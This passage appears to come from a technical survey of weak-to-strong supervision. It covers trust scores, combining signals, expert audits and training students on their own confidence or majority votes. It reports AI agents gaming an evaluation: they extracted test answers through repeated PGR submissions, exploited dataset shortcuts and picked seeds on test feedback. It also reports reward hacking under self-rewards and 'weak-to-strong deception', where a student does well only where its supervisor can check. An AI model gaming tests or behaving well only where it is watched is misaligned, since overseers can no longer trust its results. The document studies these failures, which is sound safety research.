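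Some of the advantage came from choosing easier cases. The trust function tended to select chess puzzles with low difficulty ratings. Selecting labels at random with the same mix of difficulties brought the 1.7-billion-parameter student to 24.8%, compared with 22.1% for ordinary random selection and 25.4% for the trust function. For the 14-billion-parameter student, matching the difficulty did not help. A trust score may therefore partly measure how easy a case is, and it would be less useful on disagreements if most of them are hard.

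The trust function also depends heavily on the format of the task. After training on chess puzzles, its AUROC on multiple-choice questions was 0.56, hardly better than chance. An investigator therefore needs true labels for a task with the same format, even if the questions differ. Those labels will usually come from cases that people can check, so they cannot by themselves rule out the possibility that the probe tracks what people would believe.

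A trust score measures the reliability of the weak label, not of the student's answer. If a task has only two possible answers and the label is wrong, a student that contradicts it must be right. With four possible answers, a trust score of 0.2 means the label is probably wrong, but the student may have chosen another wrong answer. The score also doesn't reflect the student's evidence. On a two-answer task, an investigator could combine the score with that evidence by using the score in place of the supervisor's confidence in the earlier formula for the odds of a correction.

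Because the trust score comes from the supervisor's activations, it may overlap less with the student's confidence than a probe on the student would. The paper does not test this, and its AUROCs cover all weak labels, not only those a student contradicts. The method also requires the supervisor's activations, so it cannot score a human reviewer's labels.

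## Combining the signals and checking them

An investigator may have several signals for the same disagreement, such as the student's confidence, a probe's reading and other supervisors' votes. Bayes' rule merges them into one probability that the student is right. For two signals,

odds of a correction = q/(1 − q) × LR(first) × LR(second, given the first)

where LR is a likelihood ratio. The last factor is the second signal's likelihood ratio among disagreements that have already passed the first. It equals the second signal's ordinary likelihood ratio if the two signals are independent, both among corrections and among mistakes.

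Suppose q is 55% and each signal passes 60% of corrections and 20% of mistakes, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The earlier example of a probe and the student's confidence compared independent signals with largely overlapping ones. The table adds one case where the signals overlap only among mistakes and another where they overlap only among corrections.

| Where the signals overlap | Corrections that pass both | Mistakes that pass both | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a correction |
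|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 4% | 9 | 92% |
| Everywhere | 60% | 20% | 3 | 79% |
| Among mistakes | 36% | 12% | 3 | 79% |
| Among corrections | 54% | 4% | 13.5 | 94% |

The harm comes from mistakes that pass both signals. If these are common enough, the second signal adds no evidence, even if it is independent of the first among corrections. If the two signals tend to pass the same corrections, a pass from both is stronger evidence of a correction.

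Without true labels, an investigator can count the disagreements that pass both signals but can't tell which kind of overlap produced the count. About 32% of all disagreements pass both in the last row and 25% in the row above, yet the last row gives much stronger evidence.

### Measured overlap between signals

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* measures the overlap between stated confidence and vote share in three reasoning models on 17 tasks. In mathematics, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. Averaging it over two samples gave 0.73, and the vote share of two samples gave 0.71. The simple average of the two signals gave 0.84, higher than either signal reached with eight samples. In science and the humanities, the gain over a single stated confidence was smaller, about six points. Changing the weights made little difference as long as both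 signals were included.

The gains were largest where the two signals ranked answers most differently, which was in mathematics and with few samples. As the number of samples grew, the rankings converged and combining the signals helped less. Some of the low correlation may be noise, because two samples can produce a vote share of only 50% or 100%. The AUROCs also cover all answers, not only disagreements with a supervisor. The two signals might overlap more on those disagreements, since a misconception can make a student both confident and consistent.

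An investigator who has true labels for some cases can fit the weights instead of choosing them. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) trains a calibrated classifier to combine stated confidence, answer probability, consistency and a measure of how ambiguous a pupil's answer is. Such a classifier can learn that two signals overlap and give each less weight, but the overlap in the labelled cases may differ from the overlap elsewhere.

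Another option is to group cases by two signals at once. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) did this with weak labels for individual steps of reasoning about how suppressing one gene affects another. The signals were whether the supervisors agreed on a step and how well they agreed, on average, on the 20 most similar steps. Training only on steps that scored high on both, about 62% of the labels, worked almost as well as training on all of them. Steps where the supervisors disagreed, but agreed on similar steps, were poor training data alone. Adding them to the first group improved results on an unseen cell type.

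The neighbour signal is an average of the same agreement scores used for the first signal, although Chan and colleagues describe the two as orthogonal. If every supervisor misjudges a whole type of step in the same way, those steps score high on both signals. The supervisors also had access to the true final answer of each problem, which weak supervisors usually would not have.

### The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher

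The *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen et al., Anthropic, April 2026) shows how much combining signals can achieve and how hard the result is to interpret. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers built three tasks with two possible answers per question. Each task had an ordinary test set and a second one from a different source or difficulty level.

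| Task | Training and ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better chat reply | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking mathematics solutions | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems, 2024 and 2025 |
| Checking programs | TACO, easy to medium | TACO, medium-hard to very hard |

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task, including training only on the supervisor's confident labels. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel on the same task, sharing findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Three of the methods the researchers describe in detail apply directly to contested labels.

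#### A probe decides which labels to train on

The method with a PGR of 0.93 begins with a Contrast-Consistent Search probe on the student's activations. The agents chose the probe's sign by majority agreement with the weak labels, which introduces a bias towards the supervisor. Each training case is then weighted by the higher of the probe's and supervisor's confidences if the two agree, or by the lower multiplied by a small constant if they disagree.

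Suppose the supervisor picks reply A with 70% confidence and the probe picks B with 90%. If the constant is 0.05, the weight is 0.035. If the probe had picked A with the same confidence, the weight would have been 0.9, about 26 times as large. The method therefore mostly leaves this case out, rather than deciding which of the two is right, and lets the student generalise from cases where they agree.

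Taking the higher confidence is also a cautious way to combine signals that agree. If the probe and supervisor were independent and preferred A with confidences of 70% and 90%, their combined odds would be 21 to 1, or about 95%. The method uses 90%, ignoring the weaker signal. But a case still gets a high weight when both signals are wrong about it.

After one pass of ordinary training, the method makes small random changes to the student and keeps moving it in directions that raise a score, which is swap consistency multiplied by the margin between the two answers. It measures this score on 200 unlabelled training cases at a time. For the contested case, a student that favours B with 80% probability in both orders scores 0.6. Moving to 95% for either A or B would raise the score to 0.9. Because this stage rewards a firm answer whether or not it is correct, the earlier training has to teach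 the student which answer to favour.

#### A model of the supervisor's errors

The method with a PGR of 0.78 calculates a probability for each answer. The prior probability that B is better comes from the untrained student's margins across prompt templates and orders (six margins for three templates). The method also estimates a noisy channel, which is the probability of each weak label given the true answer. This resembles the Dawid–Skene model, except that the error rates vary between cases, depending on the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, the spread of the margins across templates and orders, and whether the margins agree with the weak label.

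Suppose the supervisor prefers A and the margins give B a prior probability of 80%. The table shows how the result depends on the estimated channel.

| Supervisor's reliability | Chance of label A if A is better | Chance of label A if B is better | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 50% | 78% |
| Moderate | 75% | 35% | 65% |
| High | 95% | 10% | 30% |

A supervisor's effect on the prior ranges from hardly changing it, if the supervisor is unreliable, to overriding it, if the supervisor is reliable. The spread of the margins matters because six margins that all moderately favour B could have the same average as six that vary wildly. The method then trains the student on the resulting probabilities, re-estimates the channel with the student's new predictions, and repeats both steps once.

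With only one supervisor, there are no other labels to compare against when estimating its error rates, so the estimated channel relies on the student's margins. If the student is consistently wrong about a type of case, the method may attribute the conflict to supervisor error. After the first round, the student's predictions also partly reflect the weak labels. One of the channel's inputs is whether the margins agree with the weak label, so that input already contains information about the label the channel is supposed to explain. The result is therefore safer to use as a score than as a probability.

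#### Labels that fit the student's representation

The method with a PGR of 0.75 scores each weak label in four ways, using vectors from the untrained student. The scores measure whether a classifier trained on other cases predicts the label, whether the case's neighbours share it, how close those neighbours are, and whether the supervisor's confidence is near 89%. The last score penalises uncertain labels, and also very confident ones, which might reflect a shortcut. The method standardises the scores, adds them with weights, and trains the student on the highest-scoring half of the weak labels, balanced between the two answers.

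If the supervisor prefers A but the classifier predicts B and 16 of 20 neighbours are labelled B, the first two scores will be low. Suppose they are 1.5 and 1.2 standard deviations below average, while the other two are 0.5 and 1.0 above. With equal weights the total is −1.2, so the method probably discards the case. The first two scores come from the same vectors and the same weak labels, so adding them may count the same evidence twice, and systematic errors can still score well on both.

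Only the noisy-channel method estimates whether the student or the label is right when they disagree. The other two improve the student mainly by keeping doubtful labels out of its training, so a student can reach a high PGR without a good way to tell its corrections from its mistakes.

### Results on other tasks and a larger model

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best hand-tuned result on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's reliance on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker on code.

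The researchers tested the noisy-channel method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people find helpful. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The untrained model's margins were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it to choose A or B with a single token, and they suggest that letting it reason first might produce better margins.

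According to the research post, this test used the noisy-channel method, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best, although Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as a test of the agents' best method. The result is discouraging for methods that depend on untrained margins, but it provides little evidence about whether the probe-based method would work on a larger model.

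### Selection with feedback from true labels

None of the three methods takes true labels as input, but the agents used true labels to find them. Although the researchers removed all labels from the agents' workspaces, the agents could make unlimited submissions to a server that returned the PGR for each one. The agents could therefore use the test answers to choose which signals to include, how to weight them and where to set each threshold. An investigator without true labels could not repeat this search.

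Selection also inflates scores. If a method's PGR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score among 100 equally good versions would typically be about 0.13 above the average. One agent even tried many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next generation.

Some agents extracted test answers by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and checking which version got the higher PGR. They did this for the five cases they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

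The data allowed other shortcuts. In mathematics, the most common answer among the solutions to a problem was often correct, so one agent ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. In the programming task, besides recognising which model had written each program, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. The researchers had balanced right and wrong programs at every difficulty level to prevent an easier shortcut, but they did not foresee any of these shortcuts. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task.

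Running a program to check whether it works counts as a shortcut here because the experiment was meant to represent tasks that nobody can check so easily. A method that depends on running programs could have a PGR near 1 and still be useless on those tasks.

### Checking a signal when labels are missing

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that validating a stand-in for a hard task requires either predictable generalisation or a way to evaluate the hard task. Tests with withheld answers and tests on easier cases depend on predictable generalisation. An expert audit is an attempt to evaluate the hard cases directly.

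#### Withheld answers

To test a signal, the investigator chooses a task with known answers, hides the answers, trains a student on weak labels and calculates the signal for every case where the student disagrees with its weak label. Someone else then uses the answers to measure how well the signal separates corrections from mistakes. To avoid the selection problem, the investigator should choose signals and thresholds on one set of cases and use the answers to another set only once.

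*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a follow-up with agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8, uses a separate evaluator to isolate the held-out data from the agents, which makes the data harder to copy. But the evaluator still posts results to a leaderboard, and the researchers select the best method from it, so that method's score may be too high.

Even a large test may contain few mistakes. With 1,000 cases, the earlier student with 80% accuracy would make 150 corrections and 50 mistakes. If a signal passes 90 of the corrections and 10 of the mistakes, its estimated likelihood ratio is 3, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1.7 to 5.3. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 50 mistakes.

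The hidden answers may be wrong, in which case a test based on them would count some corrections as mistakes. In the chess experiments in *Trust Functions*, the learned filter sometimes accepted a supervisor's move that the dataset marked as incorrect, and the chess engine Stockfish often rated that move higher than the dataset's. Replacing the supervisor's moves with the dataset's made every student slightly less accurate.

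The bigger concern is that people have already solved these tasks, so the student's pretraining text may contain the answers. This could make its confidence and its probes more reliable than they would be on an unsolved problem. Canavan and colleagues recommend building the expected difficulties of the real task into the test, such as a misleading feature that is more salient than truth, but this helps only with difficulties that someone has anticipated.

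#### Easier labelled cases

If people can label the easier cases, an investigator can measure the signal there and hope that it works equally well on the harder ones. The evidence on generalisation from easy to hard cases is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that language models trained only on easy or only on hard data fail to generalise across the range of difficulty. It also cites earlier work in which models trained on easy data did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. These studies measured models' accuracy, and a signal could generalise better or worse than the student it measures.

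A filter can separate right answers from wrong ones well on new cases and still pass many wrong ones. In *Trust Functions*, the filter's AUROC was almost the same on two collections of mathematics problems, MATH and Omni-MATH, but 95% of the weak labels it selected on MATH were right, compared with 69% on Omni-MATH. The two tests used different supervisors, but a likely reason for the gap is that fewer of the Omni-MATH labels were right to begin with.

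The same can happen with disagreements. If q falls from 80% on easy cases to 30% on hard ones, the share of corrections among the disagreements that pass a signal falls from 92% to 56%, even if the signal's likelihood ratio stays at 3. The investigator would then need a new estimate of q.

One precaution is to develop a method on the easiest labelled cases and test it on the hardest. Wen and colleagues did roughly this with the shifted tests in their mathematics and programming tasks. But some high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on those tests, because the patterns were still present in them. The researchers therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

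#### An expert audit

The most direct check is to have experts judge a random sample of the actual disagreements without knowing which answer is the student's. This estimates q, the share of disagreements in which the student is right, which every calculation with likelihood ratios needs. If experts side with the student in 80 of 100 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

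Testing a signal takes more judgements than estimating q, because the investigator has to compare disagreements that pass with those that fail. Suppose experts judge 50 of each and find that 90% of those that pass are corrections, compared with 60% of those that fail. The difference is 30 points, with a margin of error of about 16. The signal is clearly informative, but the audit estimates its strength only roughly.

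An audit can also set the threshold. *Trust Functions* does this for weak labels, using a small labelled sample from the target task. If a fraction r of the n sampled labels above a threshold are wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The method picks the lowest threshold that keeps this limit below a target. In the paper's example, with a target of 10%, the chosen threshold kept 16% of the labels, and the actual error rate was below 10%.

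The formula is conservative. With δ = 0.05, 100 labels without an error guarantee only an error rate below 12%, and it takes 150 such labels to get below 10%. An exact calculation for the same 100 labels gives a bound of about 3%. Both guarantees require a threshold fixed in advance. They don't hold if one tries many thresholds on the same sample and keeps the best, which repeats on a small scale the agents' selection on test answers.

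These margins of error assume that the experts are right. If the true share of corrections is 80% and experts judge 90% of cases correctly, regardless of which side is right, they will side with the student only about 74% of the time. A larger sample would not remove this error. The error would be worse if the experts shared the supervisor's blind spot.

Some cases will also be too hard for the experts. Suppose they can decide only 70 of the 100 disagreements and side with the student in 56 of them. That is 80% of the decided cases, but the other 30 could all be mistakes or all be corrections, so the share of corrections in the full sample could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Leaving out the undecided cases would make the audit another test on easier cases. Experts may decide more of them by breaking each judgement into smaller questions, such as what a program sends over the network and who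 receives it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* discusses this approach but warns that it may not scale beyond human level.

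## What happens when the student is trained on a signal

Rewarding a signal changes the student until the signal rises, while reading it only measures it on a student that nobody has trained to raise it. Under reward, the signal can rise because the student answers correctly more often, but it can also rise because the student becomes more confident without learning anything about the task.

In the earlier example of gaming, a threshold's likelihood ratio fell from 3 to 1.2 because more mistakes passed. Training a student to be confident could reduce the ratio further. If 95% of corrections and 90% of mistakes passed the threshold, the ratio would be only about 1.06. The training might still be worthwhile if it made the student more accurate, but at that ratio confidence would barely help decide which disagreements to trust.

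### The auxiliary confidence loss

The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to ordinary fine-tuning is a mild form of this pressure. For a two-answer task, let f be the probability that the student gives to "unsafe" and w the probability that the supervisor gives it. The loss is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

where CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when f matches the target. The target h is the student's own prediction after hardening: 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The two terms are equivalent to training on one mixed target:

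target = (1 − α)w + αh

The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns mainly from the weak labels at first and increasingly from its own predictions.

Burns and colleagues reset t for every batch so that exactly half the cases lie above it, because their datasets contain equal numbers of each answer. This usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. An even split would do harm if the mix of answers were different. For example, if only 4 of the 32 programs in a batch were dangerous, it would harden the predictions for at least 12 safe programs to "unsafe". They note that on unbalanced data the split should be based on the supervisor's predictions.

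The rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% occurred with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. With the loss, students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, and training too long did less harm. Stopping when true accuracy peaked added only about 5 points of PGR with the loss, compared with 15 without it.

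#### Two programs with the same target

Suppose the supervisor labels two programs "safe", giving each a 10% probability of being unsafe. One is dangerous and the other is harmless. The student gives both a 70% probability of being unsafe, which corrects the supervisor on the dangerous program but is a mistake on the harmless one. If the threshold t is near 0.5, both predictions harden to 1, and both programs get the same target.

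| Weight α | Target probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.75 | 78% |

The target passes 50% when α reaches about 0.44, which for the largest students happens about 12% of the way through training. If the student still predicts "unsafe" at that point, the loss reinforces that answer despite the weak label. If the weak label has already pulled the prediction below t, h becomes 0 and the target drops to about 6%, so the loss pushes the student towards "safe" even harder than the label alone. In both cases, the two programs get the same target, so the loss cannot favour the correction over the mistake.

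Whether the loss helps depends on which disagreements remain after the start of training. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 cases and the student still contradicts it on 20. If 15 of those disagreements are corrections, keeping all 20 gives 80% accuracy. If only 8 are corrections, accuracy is 66%, which is worse than the supervisor's 70%.

Lang, Huang and Li included the confidence loss among the baselines for their selective method. The table shows the PGR.

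| Supervisor and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 4% | −11% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 45% | 59% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21% | 21% |

On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the student was 62.2% accurate and the supervisor 64.9%. Because the student was less accurate, it must have been wrong in more than half of their disagreements, so the loss preserved more mistakes than corrections. With the better supervisor, the same loss nearly doubled the PGR on this task. The failure is also surprising because Burns and colleagues had found the loss most useful when the gap between student and supervisor was large, as it was here.

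A variant accounts for the supervisor's confidence by multiplying the student's and supervisor's probabilities for each answer and rescaling the products to add up to 1. For the two programs above, this gives a target of about 21% for "unsafe", so the target agrees with the confident weak label. But this variant did even worse on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, where its PGR was −16%.

### Rewarding a model's own confidence

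Reinforcement learning can apply much stronger pressure. A model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the answer matches a known correct one, but in 2025 several groups computed it from the model's own outputs instead. These experiments show how a signal changes under training, but they had no weak supervisor, so they don't directly show what happens to corrections and mistakes.

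Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded self-certainty in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared three rewards.

| | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (harder maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
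| Reward for the true answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward for the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Reward for self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Training on self-certainty worked almost as well as training on true answers in mathematics, and better in code. After training, self-certainty still separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones on MATH500, and did so better than in a model trained on true answers. Rewarding a signal therefore doesn't always make it uninformative, at least in a short training run.

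*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same model, problems and reward, but the gains soon disappeared. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for this model and two others.

| Training steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

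At 128 problems per step, one pass through the data takes about 59 steps. By the end of the first pass, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B was less accurate than before training, whereas Zhao and colleagues report that theirs stayed near its peak accuracy for two passes. The two groups used different software and slightly different numbers of answers per problem. Such details may determine when accuracy starts to fall, which makes the timing hard to predict for a new student.

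Even the early gain came mostly from better formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B found 291 right answers on MATH500, but 31 of them did not count because they were in the wrong format. After 20 steps it found 289, with only one in the wrong format. After 40 steps the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its breakdown and the accuracy in the table both imply 261.)

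Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a change of approach. In one example, a model had to find the remainder of a polynomial division. Before training, it found the right answer but kept rechecking until it ran out of space. After 40 training steps, it gave the right answer in a short response. After 80, it set up the calculation correctly but computed 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5 as −5 instead of −13, and stopped there.

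The Instruct model, which had already gone through post-training, got worse from the start. Its next-token probabilities were already much more concentrated, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this left little underconfidence to remove. Only the model pretrained on a large amount of mathematics kept improving. A student may therefore benefit from this reward mainly on tasks it already understands well.

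### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (2025) rewards agreement instead of certainty. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1. The paper reports that a model trained this way can become more accurate than the majority votes that supplied its labels.

The two programs from the consistency example show why such a reward can raise accuracy without teaching the model anything. The student calls the dangerous program unsafe in 60% of samples and the harmless one unsafe in 90%. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer.

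| | Before training | After two rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous program called unsafe | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Harmless program called unsafe | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Average accuracy of one sample | 35% | 44% | 48% |

Accuracy rises because individual samples match the majority answer more often, but the error on the harmless program becomes almost permanent. The gap between the two answers' vote shares also shrinks from 30 points to about 3, which makes the shares less useful for comparing disagreements. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general form of the harmless program's problem, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and so becomes more popular in the next round.

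Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error in these labels into sampling noise and bias. Sampling noise is chance error, as when 21 samples happen to produce the wrong majority on the dangerous program. Bias occurs when the model's most likely answer is wrong, so taking more samples doesn't correct it. They conclude that bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, so their method deals only with noise, by training more cautiously on questions where the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

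*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority label also discards information about the other answers, so a 13–8 split and a 19–2 split produce equally firm labels. Keeping the full distribution would preserve the difference between the splits, but for our two programs it would favour the mistake.

#### Collapse into a single answer

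In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward based on 32 answers per problem. With three training sets, the model's accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about twice its starting level. With two of those sets, the peak essentially matched the one reached by training on true answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose for roughly 400–600 steps, to 75% of the final level reached by training with true answers, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

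This strategy receives the maximum reward, because a model that answers "7" to every question produces samples that all agree, even though it solves nothing. Training was more stable on a small test set, the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, where the model settled on one answer per problem and accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that once all the samples for these problems agreed, the model had nothing further to learn from the reward, whereas a large training set keeps supplying new problems on which a general habit of agreement is rewarded.

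### Good behaviour only where the supervisor can judge

A student can also stay accurate where its supervisor is competent and become worse elsewhere. Yang and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception and studied it in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They trained students on goals that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They were concerned that a student might do worse on one goal to do better on the other in cases that are within its knowledge but outside its supervisor's.

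They found this pattern both in reward modelling and when they trained models directly on preferences between replies. It became stronger as the capability gap between student and supervisor grew. Using a model of intermediate size as a stepping stone reduced it only to a limited extent. Burns and colleagues had tried the same method to improve accuracy, and found clear gains on chess puzzles, small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

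Suppose a supervisor can judge 60 of 100 cases. Before training on a second goal, the student is right on 54 of these and on 34 of the other 40. Afterwards it is right on 53 and 24. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 88% where the supervisor can judge, but from 85% to 60% where the supervisor can't. An investigator who tested the student only on the first group would miss almost all of the damage. A signal validated on the first group could also fail on the second, because the student's mistakes there have a different cause.

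This pattern could arise whether or not the student intends to deceive. Weak labels counteract the second goal only where they are reliable, so even ordinary training could push the student furthest from the intended concept in the cases the supervisor understands least.

### How each signal can fail under pressure

A student's failure to learn a label is weaker evidence that the label is wrong if the student was trained with the confidence loss, because the loss can preserve a disagreement that ordinary training would have removed. A student that intended to mislead its overseers could also learn the labels they were likely to check and resist others.

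**Confidence.** A model can often raise its certainty by changing the form of its answer. Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding the total log-probability of an answer made answers much shorter, while rewarding the average per token made them too long. When they rewarded low entropy (concentrated next-token probabilities), a small model learned to repeat one character whatever the question. A student with a reason to appear certain could also state a high confidence percentage.

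**Consistency.** A student trained to be consistent can most easily do so by giving the same answer every time. Burns and colleagues tried a gentler version, a loss that trains the student to answer a question and its paraphrase alike, and found no improvement on the language tasks they tested. An intentionally misleading student could satisfy this loss just by recognising that two questions are equivalent and repeating its wrong answer.

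**Agreement among supervisors.** This signal is harder for a student to raise directly, because becoming more certain does not change other supervisors' votes. The main danger is still that supervisors share blind spots, so rewarding the student for their approval would favour mistakes they all miss.

**Probes.** Training a student to satisfy a probe could likewise make the probe's reading less informative without making the student's answers more accurate.

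### Keeping a signal out of training

The obvious safeguard is to keep at least one signal out of training and use it only for evaluation. This works only if training on the other signals does not also raise the reserved one. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards all make a model's output less varied. A majority-vote reward does too. So if developers reward confidence and reserve vote share for the investigator, vote share will probably rise on both corrections and mistakes. An outside supervisor's vote is a better signal to reserve, provided the student has not trained on that supervisor's labels.

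Developers also have to avoid choosing between versions of the student by the reserved signal, since selection puts pressure on it too.

Keeping confidence out of training means giving up the confidence loss, which produced some of the largest gains in weak-to-strong training. One compromise would be to train two students on the same weak labels, one with the loss and one without. The first would supply the answers, and the investigator would check how much probability the second assigned to them. This would avoid the loss's direct effect on the signal, but the two students would still share errors learned from the labels and from pretraining. The experiments described here did not test this compromise.

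### Freezing the reference

Another option is to take the reward from a fixed copy of the model, so that the reward cannot drift as the student changes. Shafayat and colleagues stored the original model's majority answers and trained on those. Training was much more stable than when the labels kept updating, and performance was comparable. But when Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy to score the student's answers by self-certainty, the student learned within about 100 steps to append an extra problem that it had already solved, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Training was stable when the scorer changed along with the student.

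The difference probably comes from what each group froze. With stored answers, the student is rewarded only for reproducing them, so answering "7" to everything gets almost no reward. A frozen scorer scores whatever new text the student writes, so the student has many ways to exploit it. Stored labels therefore seem safer for a student with a fixed set of possible answers. But they preserve the original model's errors, so the harmless program above would keep the label "unsafe" throughout training.

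*Co-rewarding* (2025) tries to avoid both problems by separating the reward from the model being trained and adding supervision from a second view of the data. It reports more stable training, but a misconception that affects both views would still produce the same wrong reward.

### Stopping early and choosing easier cases

Stopping training before accuracy starts to decline can preserve most of the gain. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several sets of competition problems, and true labels for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to find that step.

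Finding the peak on easier cases may not work as well. With an entropy-based reward, one of Zhang and colleagues' models, Qwen3-4B, rose from 59% to a peak of 80% on MATH500 after 60 steps. On harder competition problems from 2025, it started at 50%, peaked at 62% after 20 steps, and had fallen to 38% by step 60. The competition set was so small that the drop from 50% to 38% amounts to only about three problems, but an investigator who can label only easy cases should allow for the possibility that accuracy on harder ones peaks earlier.

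Without true labels, an investigator can still watch for a sudden rise in the reward or in the student's distance from the original model, both of which accompanied the collapse on DAPO. However, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the models' entropy fell steadily while accuracy rose and then declined, so a slower loss of accuracy might go undetected.

Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the original model's true accuracy or by its vote share, which needs no labels. Both versions kept improving over three passes and performed about as well as training with true answers on the full set. But selecting for high vote share keeps questions that the model consistently gets wrong. Leaving out difficult cases is also less attractive when those are the ones the supervisor cannot label.

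*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a positive label only if agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out some of the other answers. Requiring strong agreement should reduce sampling noise but not consistent errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds outside evidence by using tools to check answers before they count towards the reward. If a tool can run the harmless program and show that it does nothing dangerous, that result can overturn even a unanimous vote. Where no such tool exists, the investigator needs true labels for at least some of the cases.
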